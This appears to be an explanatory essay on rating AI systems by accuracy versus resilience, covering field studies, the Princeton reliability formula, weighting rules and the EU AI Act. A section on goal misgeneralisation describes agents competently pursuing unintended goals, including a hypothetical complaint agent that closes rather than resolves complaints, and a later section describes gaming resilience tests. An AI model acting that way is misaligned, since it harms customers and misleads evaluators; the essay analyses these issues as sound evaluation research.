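Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because its cars drove by far the most miles. Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements, but its rate was seven times as high. These rates aren't a reliable comparison of safety, since some companies may have driven on harder roads than others, and a disengagement isn't a crash.

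Records like these can also show whether a system is improving. Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month and Pony AI's by about 14%, while Waymo's showed no clear trend. For AI agents, the equivalent of miles would be hours of work or the number of tool calls. Pan and colleagues say that researchers still lack a collection of field records that links agents' failures to such a count.

### Do robustness scores predict results in use?

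Buyers and regulators who have to choose between accuracy and resilience can't learn from the medical cases which better predicts how a system will do in practice. The cases show that a good test score can mislead, but the researchers didn't compare systems that differed only in measured resilience. Epic's two models, for example, differ in design, training data and definition of sepsis, so we can't attribute the new one's better results to any single difference.

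In a trial of medical advice from AI models, Bean and colleagues checked whether two kinds of test predicted how well people did with the models. Accuracy on 236 medical exam questions about the conditions in the trial was largely unrelated to participants' results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. The second test replaced the participants with language models that played the patient. These simulated users did better than the real participants, and the two groups' results were only weakly related.

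This is evidence against relying on exam accuracy. The trial didn't include a robustness score, so it isn't evidence that one would have done better. It also covered only three models, so most of the variation was between medical scenarios rather than between models.

Pan and colleagues note that most recent robustness tests for agents use simulated tasks or faults that researchers made up, as controlled fault injection does. They argue that field observations must confirm the results before anyone uses them to estimate failure rates.

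A direct test would compare systems that are about equally accurate but differ in robustness. Underspecified training can produce such systems. Researchers would run them on the same real cases and count the failures. They could avoid extra risk to patients by following the sepsis study, in which hospitals acted only on the new model's alerts while the old one calculated its scores in the background. This wouldn't work for a chatbot, because what users write next depends on its replies. Researchers would have to assign users to different systems at random, as in the trial of medical advice.

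Such a study would need many pairs of systems and a lot of data on each system. Researchers would need about 2,300 tasks per system to reliably distinguish a failure rate of 2% from one of 1%. They would need about 235,000 tasks per system for rare disasters such as a deleted database, if the rates were, say, 0.02% and 0.01%.

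## Arguments for ranking resilience above performance

Field studies have not yet shown whether resilience scores predict how well a system performs in use better than accuracy scores do, so the case for putting resilience first rests mostly on argument. Spleiss makes that case at the end of a long survey of AI regulation and past failures, in a white paper the Cloud Security Alliance released in May 2024.

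### The Cloud Security Alliance's argument

Set out as premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. Performance benchmarks are becoming saturated.
2. They measure performance in a predefined context, but people also use AI outside it.
3. Companies in a competitive market build what brings in revenue and are likely to neglect resilience.
4. In biological evolution, survival ultimately depends on adaptability, not performance.
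5. More AI systems will keep learning after release, and these need far more resilience than systems that stay the same.

The white paper concludes that regulators must prioritise resilience over performance and reward any step towards it. Its summary is milder and refers to prioritising robustness "alongside performance". The stronger version is the one that needs defending, because few people would object to measuring both.

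Spleiss defines resilience as a combination of three things:

- *Resistance* is keeping up a required minimum performance despite intrusion, manipulation, misuse or abuse.
- *Recovery* is getting back to that minimum after an incident, and depends on the time and means this takes.
- *Plasticity* is lasting change after stress, which can leave the system better or worse.

Suppose a film website requires its review classifier to stay above 80% accuracy, and somebody floods the site with strangely worded fake reviews. The classifier shows resistance if its accuracy stays above 80% throughout. It shows recovery if its accuracy falls to 60% but is back above 80% within an hour. It shows plasticity if engineers then retrain it on the fake reviews and it performs better in the next flood.

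The definition comes from psychology, and Spleiss cites *Conceptualizing and measuring psychological resilience* (Den Hartigh and Hill, 2022) for it. But Den Hartigh and Hill argue against combining resisting, bouncing back and growing, which they describe as different concepts that psychologists have confused. They would use "resilience" only for bouncing back. This matters for a ranking because the weight given to each concept could determine whether a classifier that never falls below 80% accuracy ranks above one that often does but recovers in minutes.

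### Saturated tests and predefined contexts

Benchmarks have become much more saturated since Spleiss wrote. By late 2026, leading models had nearly saturated even benchmarks of research-level mathematics. But evaluators can write harder questions, as they have many times before, so the need to replace a saturated test doesn't show that the replacement should measure resilience.

However, harder questions are not much help to a company whose own task is easy. A film website does not need to know which model is best at number theory. The models that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested on IMDB were almost equally accurate but differed much more in consistency. When models all score near the maximum on a buyer's task, consistency may distinguish them better than accuracy does. Resilience tests can also saturate. Most agents scored close to the maximum when the Princeton team simulated faults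 in the agents' tools.

The sepsis model and the Thai eye clinics both support the claim that real use differs from the context of a test. But resilience tests also have a predefined context, because somebody has to choose the typos, faults and other websites.

Rabanser and colleagues explain that to calculate a system's reliability, engineers need to know what counts as a failure, what demands the system will face and how often, and which conditions it has to withstand. None of this is well defined for AI agents. An agent might reach the right result by an unsafe route, and it might encounter any web page or tool. This open-endedness makes a resilience score a poor guide to real use, just as it does an accuracy score.

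A test can be useful without covering everything, and a classifier that fails on reworded reviews in the laboratory will probably fail on some in use. That is a good reason to test under more conditions, but not a reason for a regulator to rank the results above ordinary accuracy.

### Do markets neglect resilience?

Companies have commercial reasons to care about resilience. Rabanser and colleagues cite a survey by Anthropic of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. Failures can also be expensive. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount up to 90 days after the airline issued his ticket, even if he had already travelled. This was not the airline's policy. Air Canada refused to pay and argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal ordered the airline to pay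 damages.

The Princeton team's results suggest that developers have worked on some parts of reliability without regulators forcing them to. Recent agents give more accurate confidence ratings on average and break fewer rules, and the team suspects that developers trained for this deliberately. But agents have become only slightly more consistent from run to run.

Spleiss's claim is more convincing for resilience that buyers can't see. Anyone can look up a model's accuracy on a leaderboard, but a customer may discover only after months of use that the model breaks when a supplier changes a date format. Preventing such failures may therefore gain a developer few sales. Some failures also mainly harm people who didn't choose the system, such as hospital patients.

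Markets therefore probably produce some resilience, but too little. Regulators could, for example, make developers publish their test results, which would help buyers, and make companies pay for the harm they cause, which would protect other people. Neither measure requires anyone to rank resilience above performance.

### Does evolution favour resilience?

Spleiss supports the evolutionary premise with a well-known saying that the species that survives is the one most adaptable to change, not the strongest or most intelligent. Spleiss notes that Darwin never said this. The Darwin Correspondence Project traces the saying to Leon Megginson, a professor of management and marketing.

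*Biological species is the only possible form of existence for higher organisms* (Shcherbakov, 2010), the white paper's biological source, argues that species last by resisting evolution, because surviving means persisting and evolving means changing. On this view, the main advantage of sexual reproduction is that it slows evolution down, since mating breaks up the combination of genes that made an animal unusually successful. Shcherbakov calls this idea heretical, so it is hardly settled biology, but it is almost the opposite of the view that adaptability decides survival.

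*Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* (Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues, 2007) tested whether selection favours robustness over performance by comparing two populations of the same virus. Population A reproduced faster, but population B was more robust, since an average harmful mutation did about seven times as much damage in A. When the researchers grew equal numbers of both together, A outcompeted B. As they added increasing doses of a chemical that causes mutations, B did better against A, and above about 30 micrograms per millilitre it outcompeted A. A second such chemical produced the same trend.

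*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* (Tejero, Marín and Montero, 2011) explains such results by treating robustness as one component of fitness. In its simplest model, a type's effective fitness is its rate of reproduction multiplied by the chance that a copy keeps its qualities. Suppose a fast type has a rate of 10 and a genome of 20 letters, and loses its advantage if any letter changes. A slow type has a rate of 2, but mutations do it no further harm.

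| Chance of an error per letter | Fast type | Slow, robust type |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 × 0.99^20 = 8.2 | 2 |
| 10% | 10 × 0.9^20 = 1.2 | 2 |

The fast type and the robust type do equally well at an error rate of about 7.7%. The fast type does better below that rate and the robust type does better above it, so neither speed nor robustness has priority under selection, and the value of robustness depends on how often things go wrong.

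Suppose one classifier is 95% accurate on clean reviews and 60% accurate on garbled ones, while another is 90% and 85% accurate. The first makes fewer mistakes overall unless more than one review in six is garbled.

Biology offers one better argument for giving resilience extra weight. *Evolutionary bet-hedging in structured populations* (Overton and Sharkey, 2021) describes strategies that have lower average fitness than a rival but win because their fitness varies less. Suppose good and bad years alternate. One plant multiplies its numbers by 4 in good years and by 0.2 in bad ones, an average of 2.1. Another multiplies by 1.5 every year. After two years, the first has shrunk to 0.8 times its original number, while the second has grown to 2.25 times.

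The steadier plant does better because each year's result multiplies the last. Errors in classifying film reviews don't compound this way, since a classifier that does badly on Monday can still get just as many reviews right on Tuesday. But a company that loses the only copy of its customer database may not be in business next year. When a single failure can end or cripple an activity, resilience deserves more weight than its effect on average performance would suggest.

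Spleiss also draws on evolution to argue that AI systems should be diverse, so that one weakness can't bring them all down. This is sensible, especially because agents built on the same model tend to fail together. But diversity is a property of a group of systems, so rating each system separately can't measure it. If every developer trained for the same resilience score, their systems might even become more alike.

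### Systems that keep learning

A system that learns after release can change in ways its developers never tested. One of the failures in Spleiss's white paper is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot. In 2016, Twitter users took less than a day to teach it to post racist messages.

It is less clear that more resilience, as Spleiss defines it, would solve the problem. Plasticity includes learning from experience, which is how a system like Tay goes wrong. In *AI Resilience & Diversity* (2024), a blog post published a month after the white paper, Spleiss accepts that plasticity brings risks as well as opportunities and calls AI resilience a double-edged sword. A resilience score may also go out of date as the system learns, just as an accuracy score does.

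Ranking resilience above performance is easier to defend when resilience means recovery. If engineers keep checking a system that continues to learn, and can restore an earlier version within minutes, they can limit the damage from anything harmful it learns. For such systems, the argument supports monitoring and backups more than it supports a rating given before release.

### The argument from safety engineering

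Rabanser and colleagues argue from safety engineering rather than from markets or evolution. In aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill, engineers estimate how often a system will fail and how bad each kind of failure would be, rather than judging it by its average success. They demand much lower rates for the worst kinds of failure. American aviation regulators, for example, aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

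An average success rate doesn't measure how much harm a system's failures cause. The Princeton team imagines two file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks. The first fails by misnaming a folder or misplacing a file, while the second sometimes deletes documents permanently. A company might reasonably prefer the first even if it completed only 75% of its tasks.

The team keeps safety out of its overall reliability score for the same reason, because averaging could hide rare disasters. Its separate safety score has a milder version of the problem. The team rates the severity of each violation as 0.25, 0.5 or 1, multiplies the average severity by the share of tasks in which the agent broke a rule, and subtracts the result from 1. An agent that commits the most severe violation on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits the mildest on 4%. The most severe violation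 therefore counts as only four times as bad as the mildest, which is surely too little if it means deleting a hospital's records.

The need for reliability also grows as people stop reviewing an agent's work. If an agent makes a mistake on 10% of tasks and a reviewer catches 95% of the mistakes, only 0.5% of tasks end with an uncaught mistake. Without the reviewer, the agent would have to be 99.5% accurate to match that rate. This may be why programmers accept coding assistants that are often wrong, while the same error rate would be unacceptable in an agent that issues refunds by itself.

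The argument shows that average accuracy is not enough for an agent working alone, but not that resilience should outrank accuracy, since greater accuracy would help here too. It also gives regulators some idea of where to be strict. A film-review classifier can be wrong one time in twenty without much harm, but an agent with permission to delete files needs a tight limit on its worst mistakes.

### Would better performance bring resilience anyway?

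Two equally accurate agents can differ greatly in how predictable their failures are. Some people still consider it redundant to measure reliability separately, because they expect sufficiently capable models to be reliable. A model that was always right would indeed be perfectly consistent, and it could truthfully report that it was certain of every answer. Rabanser and colleagues accept this in an appendix, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They expect this to continue, because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve.

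The objection gets stronger as accuracy rises. At 90% accuracy, pass^4 can be as low as about 66%, but at 99% accuracy it is at least 96%. When models are this accurate on a task, a consistency test can reveal little more.

High accuracy means only that a model rarely fails under the conditions of the test. A classifier with a perfect score on a set of reviews could still fail when those reviews are reworded. High accuracy also doesn't limit how much harm the remaining failures do, and one of them might delete a database.

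Ashury-Tahan and colleagues make a more practical case against separate work on robustness. They argue that robustness comes with mastery of a task. If so, a developer who wants a robust model should make it better at the task, and people can spend less time measuring robustness.

Asking each question only once would save a lot of work. The study took 129,600 answers because each model answered every question in 24 versions. One version of each would have taken 5,400. With the same number of answers as the full study, each model could have been asked 2,400 questions per dataset instead of 100, which would cut the standard error of a 90% score from 3 points to about 0.6. No kind of rewording was especially harmful in the study, so developers had no obvious weakness to fix.

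Earlier research on images gives some support to the advice about training. Most techniques designed to improve robustness did little to help models handle natural shifts in data, while pre-training on broad data often helped. A developer with a limited budget might well get more robustness from improving the model generally than from using those techniques.

The advice to measure less is harder to accept, because a developer has to check whether mastery has brought robustness. The study's changes to the prompt were also mild. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that high performance may indicate readiness for reliable use even in health care, but the Thai clinics had trouble with a model that was very accurate in the laboratory. A small check may be enough for a mature task like sorting film reviews, but an agent that changes bookings or patient records needs much more checking.

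### A classifier that always answers "positive"

Strict priority means comparing systems by resilience first and using performance only to break ties. Under this rule, a program that labels every film review "positive" without reading it would outrank more accurate but less resilient systems, because changing a review never changes its label.

The program is useless, with an accuracy of 50% on IMDB, but it gives the same answer on every run, and no typo or rewording can change that answer. By the Princeton team's formulas, it scores 1 for outcome consistency because it either always succeeds or always fails on a given review. It also scores 1 for robustness because its accuracy is 50% before and after any edit that preserves the label.

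It even does well on the team's overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Predictability is 1 minus the average squared difference between the program's confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the program always reports 50% confidence, it scores 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. Its use of time and computing need not vary either, so its overall score is (1 + 1 + 0.75) ÷ 3, or about 0.92 out of 1. The example refutes any rule that puts such a score first, but not the method of Rabanser and colleagues, who intend people to read the score alongside accuracy.

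A supporter of ranking resilience strictly above performance could add contrast sets to the resilience tests, and the program would get exactly one review in every pair wrong. But contrast sets measure whether a system answers edited questions correctly, so the resilience score would then partly measure performance.

Spleiss's definition offers another solution, because resistance means maintaining a *required minimum* performance. If the minimum is 80%, the program fails immediately. A system then has to meet a performance requirement before its resilience is considered, and somebody has to set that requirement.

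Even when systems must meet a minimum accuracy, ranking those that pass strictly by resilience can give bad results. Suppose one classifier is 81% accurate on both original and reworded reviews, while another drops from 99% on the originals to 97% on the reworded ones. If resilience means losing as little accuracy as possible, the first classifier ranks higher, although the second is right far more often on both sets and almost any buyer would choose it.

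More consistency isn't always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would be of little use if it produced the same ideas every time. They advise users to leave out or reweight measures that conflict with the system's purpose.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A system can also be skilled and resilient and still do the wrong thing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in simple video games with reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it for good results.

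In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts on the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to move right instead of to collect coins.

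Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where an agent's skills carry over to a new environment, but it uses them to pursue something other than what its developers rewarded. By their formal definition, this happens when the agent earns little reward in the new environment and its behaviour fits the pursuit of some goal better than aimless action. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning and adds the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting.

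The cause resembles the shortcuts in film-review classifiers. In training, "go right" and "get the coin" always led to the same place, so the agent couldn't learn from its rewards which one its developers meant. In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the proportions, it usually still collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although it had far more keys than it could use.

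This is worse than an ordinary shortcut because the agent acts. An agent whose skills fail in a new environment may get stuck or cause an accident, but Langosco and colleagues warn that one whose skills still work can use them to bring about much worse outcomes. Suppose a company trains a customer-service agent to resolve complaints, but the agent learns to close them instead. If a server error prevents it from closing a complaint, a fragile agent gives up and leaves the complaint open for a person to find. A more resilient agent recovers from the error and tries again until it has closed the complaint, which leaves the customer worse off.

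Methods that normally make a system generalise better can backfire. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions and then judging how desirable they are. If its judgment is biased, better predictions make it more effective at achieving the wrong result. Rabanser and colleagues caution that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't share.

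A resilience test would reveal this failure if it moved the coin and counted how often the agent collected it, but not if it changed the obstacles and counted how often the agent survived. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it much more often. The original levels had already varied a great deal in layout and difficulty, but not in the position of the coin. To choose the right variation, developers have to guess which other goal the agent might have learned, which is much harder for an agent that handles complaints than for one that collects coins.

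## Ways to combine accuracy and resilience in a rating

Testing AI systems for both accuracy and resilience gives each system at least two scores, but a buyer has to choose one system and a regulator has to decide whether to allow each one. If one system is more accurate and another is more resilient, the decision depends on how the scores are combined.

### Three rules applied to the same two systems

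Suppose an evaluator tests two film-review classifiers on ordinary reviews and on reviews altered with typos and rewordings. System A correctly labels 95% of the ordinary reviews and 70% of the altered ones. System B scores 90% and 86%.

A *weighted average* gives the altered reviews a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and the ordinary reviews the remaining 1 − *w*:

A = 0.95 × (1 − *w*) + 0.70 × *w* = 0.95 − 0.25*w*

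B = 0.90 × (1 − *w*) + 0.86 × *w* = 0.90 − 0.04*w*

B comes out ahead when 0.21*w* is more than 0.05, which means a weight above about 0.24.

| Weight on altered reviews | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 0.900 |
| 0.10 | 0.925 | 0.896 |
| 0.24 | 0.890 | 0.890 |
| 0.50 | 0.825 | 0.880 |

A *minimum threshold* rules out any system that scores below it, whatever the weights. If a system must get at least 80% of the altered reviews right, system A is rejected, even for a website whose users never make typos.

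Luck can also affect whether a system meets a threshold when the test is small. If the threshold is 80% and the test has 100 altered reviews, a system with a true accuracy of 84% will fail about one time in nine, and one with a true accuracy of 76% will pass about one time in five. A regulator who sets a threshold therefore also has to specify how many questions the test needs.

*Separate reporting* means publishing both scores and leaving the choice to the reader. A website with few altered reviews can reasonably choose A, and one with many can reasonably choose B. But readers have to work out what the scores mean for them, and many will just sort the table by its first column.

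Publishers can also stop reporting the second score. HELM reported robustness alongside accuracy in 2022, but Stanford launched two later general leaderboards, HELM Lite in 2023 and HELM Capabilities in 2025, without a robustness score.

### Where the weight should come from

The weight can look like a matter of taste, but if every error costs the same, there is a right answer. Let *s* be the share of reviews in actual use that are altered in the way the test alters them. The share of all reviews that a system gets right is then:

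(1 − *s*) × accuracy on ordinary reviews + *s* × accuracy on altered reviews

This is the weighted average with *w* = *s*. To minimize errors, a website should choose B if more than 24% of its reviews are altered, and A otherwise.

The website can estimate this share from a sample. If 60 of 400 recent reviews have typos or odd wording like those in the test, the estimated share is 15% with a standard error of about 2 points, so A is the better choice. If 100 do, the true share could easily be above or below 24%, but the choice hardly matters because at 25% the two systems differ by only a quarter of a percentage point.

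In practice there are several kinds of alteration, and the calculation needs a term for each, with its own share and accuracy. Matching the test to real use is harder. A test with one word in ten misspelled will give the wrong accuracy for users who misspell one in fifty.

The method doesn't work for contrast sets. People don't write reviews by editing reviews that express the opposite opinion, so there is no share of such reviews to count. The closest equivalent is the share of reviews in which a shortcut gives the wrong label, and estimating that requires knowing which shortcuts the system uses.

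Errors often don't cost the same. Suppose a clinic uses a similar classifier to pick out urgent messages from patients. People who are very ill may write less carefully than people who want to move an appointment, so a missed message with typos is more likely to be an emergency. If an error on an altered message costs *r* times as much as an error on an ordinary one, the right weight is:

*w* = *sr* ÷ (1 − *s* + *sr*)

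With 10% of messages altered and every error equally harmful, the weight is 0.10 and the clinic should choose A. If errors on altered messages do five times as much harm, the weight rises to 0.36 and B is better. B becomes the better choice when they do about 2.8 times as much harm. The weight can also be lower than the share of altered inputs. If 40% of a website's reviews are garbled but most of those are spam that nobody reads, and an error on a garbled review does a fifth as much harm as an error on a clean one, the weight is only 0.12.

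Weighting accuracy scores this way assumes that the harm from an error depends on the input and not on the system. That is false for agents such as two file managers, one of which misplaces documents while the other deletes them. No weighting of their accuracy scores reflects that difference, so a buyer has to measure the harm from their errors directly.

A threshold is easier to justify when a certain level of failure is unacceptable whatever the benefits, for instance because the company would not survive it or because the people harmed never agreed to the risk. A threshold of 80% would only force the film website to use a system that makes more mistakes.

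### The Cloud Security Alliance's score

Spleiss proposed a way to score resilience in the white paper that argues for putting it first. A rating might look like 16:5-8-3, where 16 is the total and the other numbers are the points for resistance, recovery and plasticity. Spleiss suggested that a company combining several AI systems could use the three component scores to see how the systems' strengths differ. Spleiss also suggested that a third party should do the rating in regulated industries.

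Publishing the component scores along with the total is a good idea, because systems rated 16:5-8-3 and 16:8-5-3 have the same total but different strengths. The first recovers better after a disruption, and the second is harder to disrupt, so a hospital that can't tolerate any interruption would want the second.

Most of the score is still undefined, however. The white paper names no tests and gives no formula for turning results into points. It doesn't specify how many minutes of downtime lower the recovery score by one point, or how large a loss of accuracy lowers the resistance score by one point, yet the total treats the two points as equal. The scale is also unclear, because the proposed score runs from 0 to 10 but the example adds up to 16.

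Plasticity is the hardest part to interpret, because lasting change after stress can be an improvement or permanent damage. A 3 for plasticity could mean that the system learns little from incidents or that it is hard to break. The score also leaves out how well a system performs above the required minimum, so a buyer can't use it to judge whether a more resilient system is worth a loss of accuracy.

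### The Princeton formula

Rabanser and colleagues do give a full formula for rating AI agents:

reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) ÷ 3

Consistency is the average of three scores, for results, sequences of actions, and use of resources such as time and money. Robustness is also the average of three scores, for faults in tools, changes in data format, and rewording, so rewording counts for one ninth of the total.

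The weight given to rewording can be far too small. If A and B were agents and their altered questions were reworded instructions, their scores for rewording would be 0.70 ÷ 0.95 = 0.74 and 0.86 ÷ 0.90 = 0.96. This difference of 0.22 would change the overall score by only 0.02. For a company whose customers all phrase their requests differently, the difference might matter more than everything else in the formula. Rabanser and colleagues call the equal weights a default and advise users to look at the individual measures that matter for their application.

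The team leaves safety out of the average because rare disasters would be hard to see in a high mean. It treats any worsening of its safety measures as a hard constraint, so its scheme combines an average with a threshold. *Key Findings* goes further and recommends that organisations set minimum levels for consistency as well as safety before deploying an agent.

The formula also leaves out accuracy, and adding it would cause a problem because each robustness score is accuracy on altered questions divided by accuracy on ordinary ones. Suppose B's developer raises its accuracy on ordinary questions from 90% to 95% while its accuracy on altered ones stays at 86%. The system has improved, but its ratio drops from 0.956 to 0.905, and an equal average of accuracy and the ratio stays at 0.928. A rating that combines accuracy and robustness should use accuracy on altered questions, as in the first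 example, instead of the ratio.

### Dynascore and exchange rates

Averages also work poorly when the scores have different units. *Utility Is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) criticised leaderboards for ranking language models by accuracy alone, when users also care about qualities such as size and speed. No single ranking can suit users who value these differently.

Dynascore, introduced in *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021), combines accuracy, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness into one score, using weights that each user chooses. To make the units comparable, it uses an idea from economics, the rate at which people trade one good for another. It orders the models on the leaderboard by accuracy and calculates how much each other score changes, on average, per point of accuracy. If robustness typically changes by three points for each point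 of accuracy, then three points of robustness count as much as one point of accuracy, before the user's weights are applied.

Letting users choose the weights is a clear improvement on a fixed average. But the exchange rate depends on which models happen to be on the leaderboard and doesn't reflect the consequences of errors. With only A and B, robustness differs by 16 points and accuracy by 5, so the rate is 3.2, and the two systems tie exactly under equal weights. Adding a third system with 80% accuracy on ordinary reviews can break the tie in either direction, even though A and B haven't changed and nobody would buy the third system. If it gets 60% of the altered reviews right, the average rate falls to 2.9 and B beats A. If it gets 50% right, the rate rises to 3.4 and A beats B.

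### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, the most detailed law on the subject, doesn't combine the scores. Article 15 applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in education or critical infrastructure, but almost certainly not to a film-review classifier. It requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". It mentions technical redundancy, such as backups, as one way to achieve resilience.

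The Act requires an appropriate level of both accuracy and robustness. Read literally, "as resilient as possible" is a stronger demand than "appropriate" and might seem to support Spleiss, but the article doesn't require providers to give up accuracy for resilience. Of the three rules, a pair of thresholds is closest to what the Act requires, though the Act doesn't specify the numbers.

Technical standards are supposed to make these requirements concrete. A provider that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Partly for this reason, the EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, and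 from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws already cover. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had been published.

The standards for accuracy and robustness are at an early stage. The European Commission asked for specifications on each. At one point a single document was planned to cover both, and Spain's AI supervisor mentions it in its non-binding guides to accuracy and robustness. By July 2026, *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed a transparency standard under that document's number. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for a separate robustness standard. DIN gives the same date for an accuracy standard.

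That leaves 16 months before the first high-risk rules apply, while the quality-management standard took more than three years from the Commission's request. Providers may well have to decide for themselves what level of robustness is appropriate. Two separate documents are also less likely than a joint one to include guidance on choosing between a system like A and one like B.

In the United States, the NIST framework is voluntary and sets no thresholds or weights. It describes validity and reliability as the basis for the other qualities of a trustworthy system, including resilience, and notes that organisations usually have to make trade-offs that depend on the setting. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, where the right weight depends on the inputs and the costs, but it doesn't give buyers a number for comparing systems.

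### Turning the Act into tests

Researchers have tried to fill the gap before the standards arrive. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) matched the Act's requirements to existing benchmarks for language models and tested 12 models. They stress that this is not an official check of compliance.

They measure robustness by how much a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changes when the questions are paraphrased or contain spelling errors or dialect. They also use the contrast sets for IMDB and BoolQ, and two tests of whether a model contradicts itself.

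The misspelled questions fit the legal wording fairly well, since a typo is an error in the input. The contrast sets fit less well, because a question like "Did George Washington live in the White House?" contains no error, fault or inconsistency, and a model that answers yes is wrong. Contrast sets are worth including, but they are better evidence of whether a system is accurate enough than of whether it withstands faults.

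The larger gap is that Guldimann and colleagues tested models in isolation, while the Act applies its resilience requirement to whole systems. Redundancy and backups lie outside the model, so they couldn't check what happens when a database times out or whether anyone can restore the service. The Princeton team's simulated tool faults come closer to testing this part of the article than anything in COMPL-AI.

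COMPL-AI scores each benchmark from 0 to 1 and takes simple averages, on the grounds that the Act does not rank its requirements by importance. The table shows the results for four of the models. "Robustness and safety" also includes resistance to attacks, such as prompts that try to make the model ignore its instructions.

| Model | Robustness and safety | Average over five principles |
|---|---|---|
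| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Yi-34B Chat | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Llama 2-70B Chat | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 0.40 | 0.72 |

Mistral-7B scores less than half as high as GPT-4 Turbo on robustness and safety but is only 12 points behind overall, partly because two of the five principles hardly separate the models. Every model scored at least 0.99 on privacy, which Guldimann and colleagues blame on weak tests, and at least 0.96 on social and environmental well-being. These scores raise every model's average and reduce the effect of differences on the other principles.

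The absence of a hierarchy among the requirements is also a poor reason to average their scores. A provider has to meet every requirement that applies to it, so good privacy doesn't make up for a failure on robustness. Setting a separate threshold for each requirement would follow the Act more closely. Guldimann and colleagues do publish the separate scores, and say they aim to show developers what to improve rather than to rank models.

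### Training for the resilience test

Any of these schemes gives developers a reason to raise the resilience score, which they can do without making a system much more resilient. HELM's typo test, for example, uses a known list of misspellings, lower-case letters and extra spaces. A developer could add a small program that corrects those misspellings, converts everything to lower case and removes the extra spaces before the text reaches a film-review classifier. This would be a legitimate improvement, since some users do make those typos, but the score would rise much more than the classifier's ability to handle slang, missing words or reviews from a new website.

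Consistency is even easier to raise. Suppose an airline's agent gets a request right 80% of the time, so its chance of being right four times in a row is 41%. If the developer stores the agent's first answer and repeats it to everyone, that chance rises to 80% and the agent looks perfectly consistent. Each customer still has an 80% chance of getting the right answer, but if the first answer was wrong, they all get the wrong one.

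The contrast sets have a different weakness. Gardner and colleagues published them in 2020, so a language model may have been trained on the edited reviews, possibly with their labels. A high score on them is therefore weaker evidence in 2026 than it was in 2020.

Accuracy tests have all these problems too, so gaming is no reason to prefer accuracy, but moving weight from accuracy to resilience won't make a rating harder to game. Research on image models suggests that the damage from gaming could be considerable, because training that improved one kind of robustness often did little for the others.

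It helps to keep the questions private, as Google DeepMind does with most of Humanity's First Exam. *Key Findings* recommends using a program to generate new tests, with renamed data fields, reordered responses and new faults, and repeating them at regular intervals to catch systems that get worse unnoticed. New questions prevent memorisation, but a developer can still train a system for the features the program varies and overlook those it keeps fixed, such as the position of the coin in CoinRun.

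An auditor could also add one unannounced type of alteration and change it each year. If a system loses 2 points on the published types and 15 on the secret one, its developer may have trained it for the published ones. The secret type may also just be harder, so the auditor would need to test people and older systems on it as well.
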